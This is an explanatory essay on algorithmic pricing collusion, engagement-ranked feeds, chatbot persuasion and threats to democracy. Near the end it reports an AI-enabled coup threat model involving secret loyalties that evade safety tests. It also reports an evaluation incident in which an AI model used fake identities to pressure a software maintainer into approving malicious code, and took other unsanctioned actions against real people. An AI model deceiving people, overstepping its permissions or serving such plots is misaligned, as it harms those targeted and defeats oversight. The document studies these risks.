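In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven other learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Sellers have an unusually strong incentive to undercut each other when the cheapest gets every customer, so these results don't refute the earlier ones, which came from a market where customers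 differ in taste. But they make it unlikely that learning programs generally collude.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports for the whole country from 2016 to 2018. Stations don't announce when they install pricing software, so the economists looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

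When a station with no competitor in its postcode adopted, its margin did not change significantly. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, if both did. In the journal version, which Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three adopted.

Better demand forecasting alone should have helped the lone stations too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which also suggests that it was learning. By then, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

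Even so, the economists had to infer which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked. Harrington (2024) notes that a product from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany, so some competing stations may have been using the same software. In that case, the higher margins might result from the supplier's design rather than from what separate programs learned.

People can also hinder collusion between pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. Many did, but they kept overriding it and undercutting its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The experiment found only limited evidence of collusion. Firms that expected the software to raise profits might interfere less.

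### Pricing by language model

Slow learning is much less of an obstacle for language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each firm's agent received past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

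Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, and the firms' combined profits under it came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower under the other prompt, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Someone reading the two prompts would probably not guess that one of them costs customers more. The main results also held in a later test with GPT-5.2.

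The agents wrote plans for themselves between periods, and some of these plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this text affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change.

Real competitors are rarely so alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mainly using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents, but not "short-sighted" ones, to maximise profit over a long period.

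| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller (both patient) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion mostly weakens when sellers differ in their goals, data or type of software. A difference in model size, however, barely changed the final price, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding one competitor may not solve the problem, given the rise to 36% with three sellers.

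How a firm connects the model to its market also affects prices. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, competition pushed prices down. A regulator who inspected only the model and the prompt would therefore miss part of the cause of high prices.

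These are all laboratory results, but firms have started to use such tools. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace among those that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

### RealPage and the law on agreements

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to lawsuits against it, landlords who were supposed to be competing supplied private data about their flats, including the rents tenants actually paid. The lawsuits say the software pooled this data and used it to recommend rents to those landlords. A landlord can normally see the rents a competitor advertises, but not the rents it accepts or how many of its flats are empty.

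The plaintiffs argued that the landlords were part of a conspiracy with RealPage at its centre. Under their legal theory, landlords could conspire without meeting if each gave its data to RealPage and followed its recommendations, understanding that competitors were doing the same. They also argued that exchanging private data harmed competition in itself, whatever rent each landlord charged.

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements total $359,925,000, according to the official claims website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to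 use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices. The court never ruled on whether there was a conspiracy.

Governments brought their own cases. RealPage settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025, agreeing to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Landlords have been settling separately. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and the District of Columbia reached deals worth $9.3 million with two other landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

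The restriction on data has some experimental support. A seller can't retaliate against a rival's price cut without seeing it, and in the market that Keppo and colleagues built, giving one seller less data on its rival's prices reduced the price rise from 22% to 7%.

In 2025 New York State restricted landlords' use of software that pools data from different owners to set rents, and California extended its antitrust law to pricing algorithms that competitors share. Both laws respond to the RealPage pattern, in which people sign contracts with a common supplier and give it their data. A court can examine those contracts and ask what the landlords knew.

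The two petrol stations in the worked example have no common supplier and exchange no private information. A prosecutor who obtained everything they had would find two tables of numbers, each with a slightly lower entry for cutting the price than for keeping it high. Many countries outlaw only explicit agreements to coordinate prices, as *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out. One proposal in the US Congress would ban communication between the programs, but that would change nothing here because the only signal that passes between them is the posted price.

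The law could punish the high price itself, but a station may charge more because its costs went up or because drivers like its coffee. A court also cannot sensibly order a business to ignore what its competitor charged last week, since competition consists mostly of reacting to competitors. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities should judge pricing agents by their results, because nobody can reliably tell why the agents set the prices they do. They also suggest that authorities should consider whether a merger would leave competitors with the same pricing goals or software. This approach seems more promising than looking for an agreement, though it requires regulators to estimate what the competitive price would have been.

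### Trading

Trading programs can harm their own users. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices dropped sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report by the American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

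More capable software could create a similar problem if many firms rely on the same few models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that such firms might take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. Hansen and Lee, in a 2025 Federal Reserve discussion paper, repeated classic experiments on herding with language models as the traders. The models followed the crowd less than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. This is some reassurance about imitation, but identical models reading the same news could still sell together without copying each other.

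### Work

Software also directs people's work. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), the OECD defines *algorithmic management* as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and dismiss these workers, assign them jobs and set their pay. The practice began in food delivery and taxi services and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

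A courier is in a different position from a driver buying petrol, because the software that sets the courier's pay also assigns jobs and can close the courier's account. If it offers fewer jobs to couriers who turn down badly paid ones, it can hold pay down without anyone announcing a pay cut. Couriers can't easily tell whether this is happening.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It also includes measures to help determine whether someone is really an employee. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the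 deadline to implement law*, 2026), so couriers in most of the EU do not yet have the full national rules it calls for.

The directive covers work organised through digital platforms, so it generally wouldn't apply to an ordinary shop or warehouse that used the same software to manage its own employees. It probably wouldn't apply to a European version of Luna's shop either.

### What the owners chose

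The crash of May 2010 came from the way the investor's and traders' programs reacted to one another. Nobody chose it; the investor wanted to sell its contracts, and the traders wanted a small profit on each deal. A delivery company, by contrast, chooses what its software rewards and when it closes an account, and can change both. Landlords chose to give RealPage their data and use its recommendations, whether or not that amounted to a conspiracy.

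The petrol stations are harder to classify. An owner who installed the software in 2017 wanted more profit but may not have known how the program would produce it. If the programs learned to retaliate by themselves, nobody chose that strategy. But after a year or so, owners in fully automated markets would have seen in their accounts that their margins had risen. An owner who kept the software after that was choosing to accept the result, even without being able to explain it. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, makes a similar point about companies: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Drivers in the fully automated markets paid about 4 cents more per litre and had no way of knowing which stations used the software.

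## Do such systems change what people believe and value?

The German pricing programs may have learned to keep petrol expensive without anyone planning it. Social media feeds could change political opinion in a similar way. On most large platforms, software orders the posts in a user's feed by predicting what the user will react to. That task isn't political, but if posts from one political side get more reactions, the software will show more of them, and some readers may change their minds.

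### How a feed ranks posts

X (2026) describes the process in the code it published for its "For You" feed. The software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere on the platform that match the user's past reactions, and removes duplicates and posts from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying, lingering on it or reporting it. The post's score is

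$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a)$$

where *P*(*a*) is the predicted probability of action *a*, and *w*ₐ is the weight that action carries. Actions such as blocking the author have negative weights. After a few adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

X's 2026 release appears to leave out the weights, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. But in March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published weights that counted a like as half a repost and a reply as 27 reposts (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter soon changed these weights, as platforms often do. The table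 applies the March 2023 weights to two invented posts, counting only three actions.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a neighbour's dog | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195 |
| Insult to a politician | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.85 |

The user is more likely to like the dog, but the insult scores four times as high because the user might argue with it, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

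People don't always want to see the posts they react to. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their algorithmic feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, according to the study's 2023 preprint. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of that size takes a tweet from the middle of the range to above about 59% of the others. Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall but valued its political tweets less.

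A feed can also pick up a political slant from its users. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI argues that Elon Musk, who owns X, no longer needs programmers to write his views into the code, because right-wing and populist accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions and the model has learned to promote whatever gets reactions. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. An owner could also tilt a feed on purpose by changing the weights.

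### The experiment on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether the algorithmic feed changes users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between this feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did not need X's permission, because any user could change the setting. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

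Participants started with different settings, so this was in effect two experiments. Of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithm and the rest did not. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, some switched it off and the rest kept it. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the effects of switching the algorithm on.

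| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
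| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

People who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky (interval 1.8 to 13.0). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7). Several of these intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be small.

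Seven weeks of posts apparently changed what some people thought about the news, but the switch did not detectably change which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other. The change in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common. The researchers also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. An instruction from Musk is therefore unlikely to fully explain the slant, though the experiment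 can't show whether the model learned it or somebody chose it.

### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Even if the algorithm makes people more conservative, those who left it did not become more liberal. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why. Among users who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so users who go back to it keep seeing posts from activists they found through the algorithm.

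The researchers checked this by looking at what each person's chronological feed contained, or would have contained, at the end. Compared with staying on the chronological feed, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 15.5), even though that feed doesn't use the algorithm.

However, the two results come from different people, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who change a default setting may be unusual in ways that no survey recorded. The explanation is plausible and has some direct support, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

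### Why the Facebook experiments found nothing

The X result seems to contradict earlier experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but cut posts by politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% of what users saw. Among 23,377 users, they found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

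Most of the conflict between the results disappears when one compares similar interventions and outcomes. Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off, and doing so did not change opinions in the X experiment either. By 2020, many Facebook users had had years to add the friends, pages and groups that its software suggested. Hostility between the parties did not change in any of the three experiments. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the effects on X, so they could have missed slightly smaller ones.

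Some of the difference between the X and Facebook results may reflect a real difference between the platforms. About half the posts that participants saw on X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw (the studies classified posts differently, so the comparison is rough). An algorithm has less chance to change people's politics when it ranks less political content. To test the explanation about followed accounts on Facebook, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, and such people are hard to find.

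All three experiments were also limited to changing the feeds of a few thousand people. If a platform changed every feed at once, politicians and activists would presumably write different posts, and the effect might be much larger.

Later experiments did reduce hostility between the parties, using rankings designed to do so. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 users a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings promoted compassionate or curious posts, for example, and another added news. Over six months, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape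 Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had earlier produced an improvement of about 2 degrees on X in ten days. In the longer experiment, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a calmer feed does not necessarily reduce the use of a platform.

### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can write an argument for one reader and answer that reader's objections, whereas a feed chooses among existing posts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best performers could win £1,000. The figures below are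 relative to a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them.

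The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports a similar problem in earlier experiments, where the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

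When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also increased the amount people gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

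But all these people had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

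Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy were a ballot proposal, eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation would have moved it by 21. The interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may be zero on this measure. On a finer index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which is just distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

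The covert assistant had few chances to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the assistant did raise it, it typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, users rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

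The contrast between 1 point and 21 probably exaggerates the lasting difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of this kind of effect disappears within months. A company could also go further than a discreet instruction, for example by training the model to persuade. But Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

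The feed on X, which may have had no political purpose, moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than three times the effect of the chatbot secretly instructed to persuade. The studies covered different people and issues, so the ratio means little. But a feed has an advantage over a chatbot because it can show political posts to people who never asked about politics, and users expect it to.

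### Norms, language and taste

Feeds can also change what people think others find acceptable. William Brady and colleagues tested this on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement-ranked feed underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. A third feed, which limited the influence of extreme users, made these estimates more accurate.

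In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people themselves posted, liked or shared. People might start to behave differently if they spent years misjudging what others will tolerate, but the experiment was too short to show this. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other groups.

The evidence on language and taste is even thinner. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported that speakers in academic YouTube videos used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. The same year, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Neither study measured whether people's values changed. A fashion for one word is probably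 harmless, and stories written for an experiment can't show whether novels are becoming more uniform.

### Persuasion without a persuader

Parents, newspapers and campaigns all influence people's political opinions. Democracies can cope with this influence by exposing the purpose behind it. Readers who know that a newspaper's owner wants lower taxes can discount its editorials. Opponents can answer a speech, and the law can make an advertisement name its sponsor.

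Asking about motives works less well with a feed. X's software has states that predict users' reactions and, loosely, the goal of getting those reactions, so it comes close to being an agent in List's sense. But it may have no goal that concerns Ukraine, so a user who asks why it wanted to turn people against Zelensky may be asking about a motive it never had. The people who wrote the posts had motives, but they didn't choose who would see the posts.

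The audit by Milli and colleagues is evidence against the view that people changed their minds simply through free debate. If users value the political tweets that an algorithm picks less than the latest ones from accounts they follow, then the algorithm is not simply giving them the debate they would choose. The free-debate view still has some merit, since nobody forced people to follow the accounts they liked, and they may have changed their minds because they heard good arguments.

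Whether people would accept the influence if they knew how it worked may be a more useful test than whether somebody intended it. The covert chatbot probably fails this test, given how its users reacted to even a hint of bias. The engagement feed is a less clear case, because many people know roughly how it works and use it anyway. But most don't know which way it shifts their opinions, and they have to judge the feed with opinions it has helped to form. Gauthier and colleagues could measure the feed's effect on X only because X let users choose between two feeds. On a platform without that choice, users would have a much harder time finding out how the feed affects them.

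## How could such systems work against democratic processes?

X's feed moved political opinion without, as far as anyone has shown, a political aim. Other uses of AI could damage democracy more directly. A small group could use it to seize a government, a campaign could bury officials in false messages from the public, and an AI agent could put pressure on someone whose approval it needs. (Citizens might also lose influence slowly, without any attack, but that is a separate danger.)

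### Seizing power without soldiers

Nobody can take over a country alone. A president who wants to shut down parliament needs soldiers to surround the building, police to hold back the crowd, and officials to keep the government running the next morning. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. An army commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

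Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed. Refusal works best when the plotters need many people and enough of those people expect others to refuse too.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses the argument in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The route has four steps.

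1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and military planners.
2. Governments replace people with it, perhaps to save money or to keep up with a rival country.
3. A few people gain control over what it will do. A head of government might order systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model, which safety tests then miss. Or insiders might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.
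4. The group acts, and too few people remain in a position to refuse.

Replacing people with AI matters so much because copies of one model will probably all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 100 officers and each has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of a model with the same 95% chance of obeying do the job instead, the chance that all of them obey stays close to 95%. This example exaggerates the difference, because real officers influence one another and a coup can survive some refusals. But if the model reliably refuses, the plotters lose all 100 copies at once.

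History supports the claim that coups need cooperation. The rest of the argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The second step is the weakest, because it requires somebody to give AI a large share of the state's force without keeping a way to stop it.

The replacement would not have to be complete, though, because a single line of command without people in it is enough. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a case set in 2032. A president who is losing an election tells an AI adviser to have her opponent killed. The adviser passes the order to a team of military AI agents, which hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Many human officers still serve in this army, but none of them receives the order.

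### Flooding the channels of participation

Governments learn what the public thinks partly through consultations, petitions and letters to representatives. Ten thousand letters used to be evidence that thousands of people cared enough to write or at least sign one. With a language model, one person can produce ten thousand different letters. Officials who take them at face value get a false picture of public opinion. If officials start to ignore mass correspondence, they also ignore letters from real citizens, so the generated letters can do harm even when everybody knows about them.

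Large-scale fraud in public consultations and petitions predates language models. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that a 2017 federal consultation on net neutrality (rules that make internet providers treat all traffic alike) had received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies, which opposed the rules, produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. A 19-year-old student who supported the rules sent another 7.7 million under invented names. In 2016, House of Commons officials removed about 77,000 suspect signatures from an online petition for a second referendum on EU membership.

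Language models make such fraud harder to spot because the messages no longer share wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, sent 1,001 generated comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner later sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rate for the generated emails was only about two percentage points lower.

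In 2025, a campaign in Southern California used AI tools to oppose proposed limits on gas appliances. The regional air quality agency received more than 20,000 messages against the limits, and its board then rejected the limits. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the messages had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy. Agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written any message. Nobody has established how many of the messages were fake or whether the messages changed the vote.

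AI systems can also pose as people in a debate over a long period. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for about four months, with personas that included a trauma counsellor. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. In *Science* in 2026, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned of coordinated "swarms" of such personas that would maintain their identities for long periods and adapt to people's responses. Swarms that sway a national debate are still a forecast, and so is an AI agent that runs a whole signature drive with invented supporters.

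Flooding a government with comments or signatures works only if their number affects the outcome. American agencies have to respond to the arguments in public comments rather than count them, so a million versions of a bad argument should carry no more weight than one. Numbers do matter for ballot petitions, but officials can check the signatures against the electoral roll. In Michigan in 2022, they found so many signatures forged by paid human collectors that five candidates for governor failed to qualify for the ballot. Consultations usually have no such check, and requiring proof of identity would put off some of the people whose views the government needs.

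### Pressure on the person who decides

An AI agent might also pressure a decision-maker without anyone telling it to. This could happen when the agent needs a person's approval to reach its goal, deceiving that person looks like a way to get it, and nobody is watching closely enough to intervene. For example, a property developer's agent instructed to win planning permission might invent a group of neighbours who support the project.

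In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the software, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. This was the worst case in an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* records no evidence of real-world harm.

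AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about a fifth. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

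AISI concluded that the model took these actions to complete the task. Nobody had told the model to deceive people. AISI had not prohibited deception either, because it thought such an instruction unnecessary for a model with safety training. Some versions of the task also wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. This explains only part of the behaviour, because the model also took unpermitted actions in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

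One possible excuse is that the model thought everyone it met was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by recreating the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less striking results.

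Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that the researchers asked the model these questions separately, so it did not receive a warning and then carry on in each trial. But the model rarely stopped by itself. It stopped in 2% of replays when Anthropic restarted it from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% in a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real. AISI could not tell whether the model's reasoning caused its behaviour or only justified what it was already doing.

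The model targeted a software maintainer, not a public official, under conditions that ordinary users don't have. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It still seems reasonable to infer that a planning officer or a member of parliament could be targeted in the same way, because the maintainer was in a similar position. One person had the power to say no, and false supporters tried to wear that person down. The attempt failed because people were suspicious. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

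AI can undermine democratic processes in these ways without hating people, wanting power or feeling anything. The agents in the bus story carry out an order, and a comment generator writes what a campaigner asks for. Mythos 5 had a goal in List's sense, to obtain a piece of data, and the maintainer's approval was a step toward it. Unlike Harari's mercenaries, who needed to want the country they conquered, an agent needs only a task and too little regard for the people in its way. Lack of feeling may even remove a restraint, since many human campaigners would be ashamed to invent a neighbour, and software without experience would need something else to stop it.

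### Can AI be made to refuse?

Human refusal has stopped coups, so one remedy is to build AI that also refuses to take part. Anthropic tries to train Claude to do this. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

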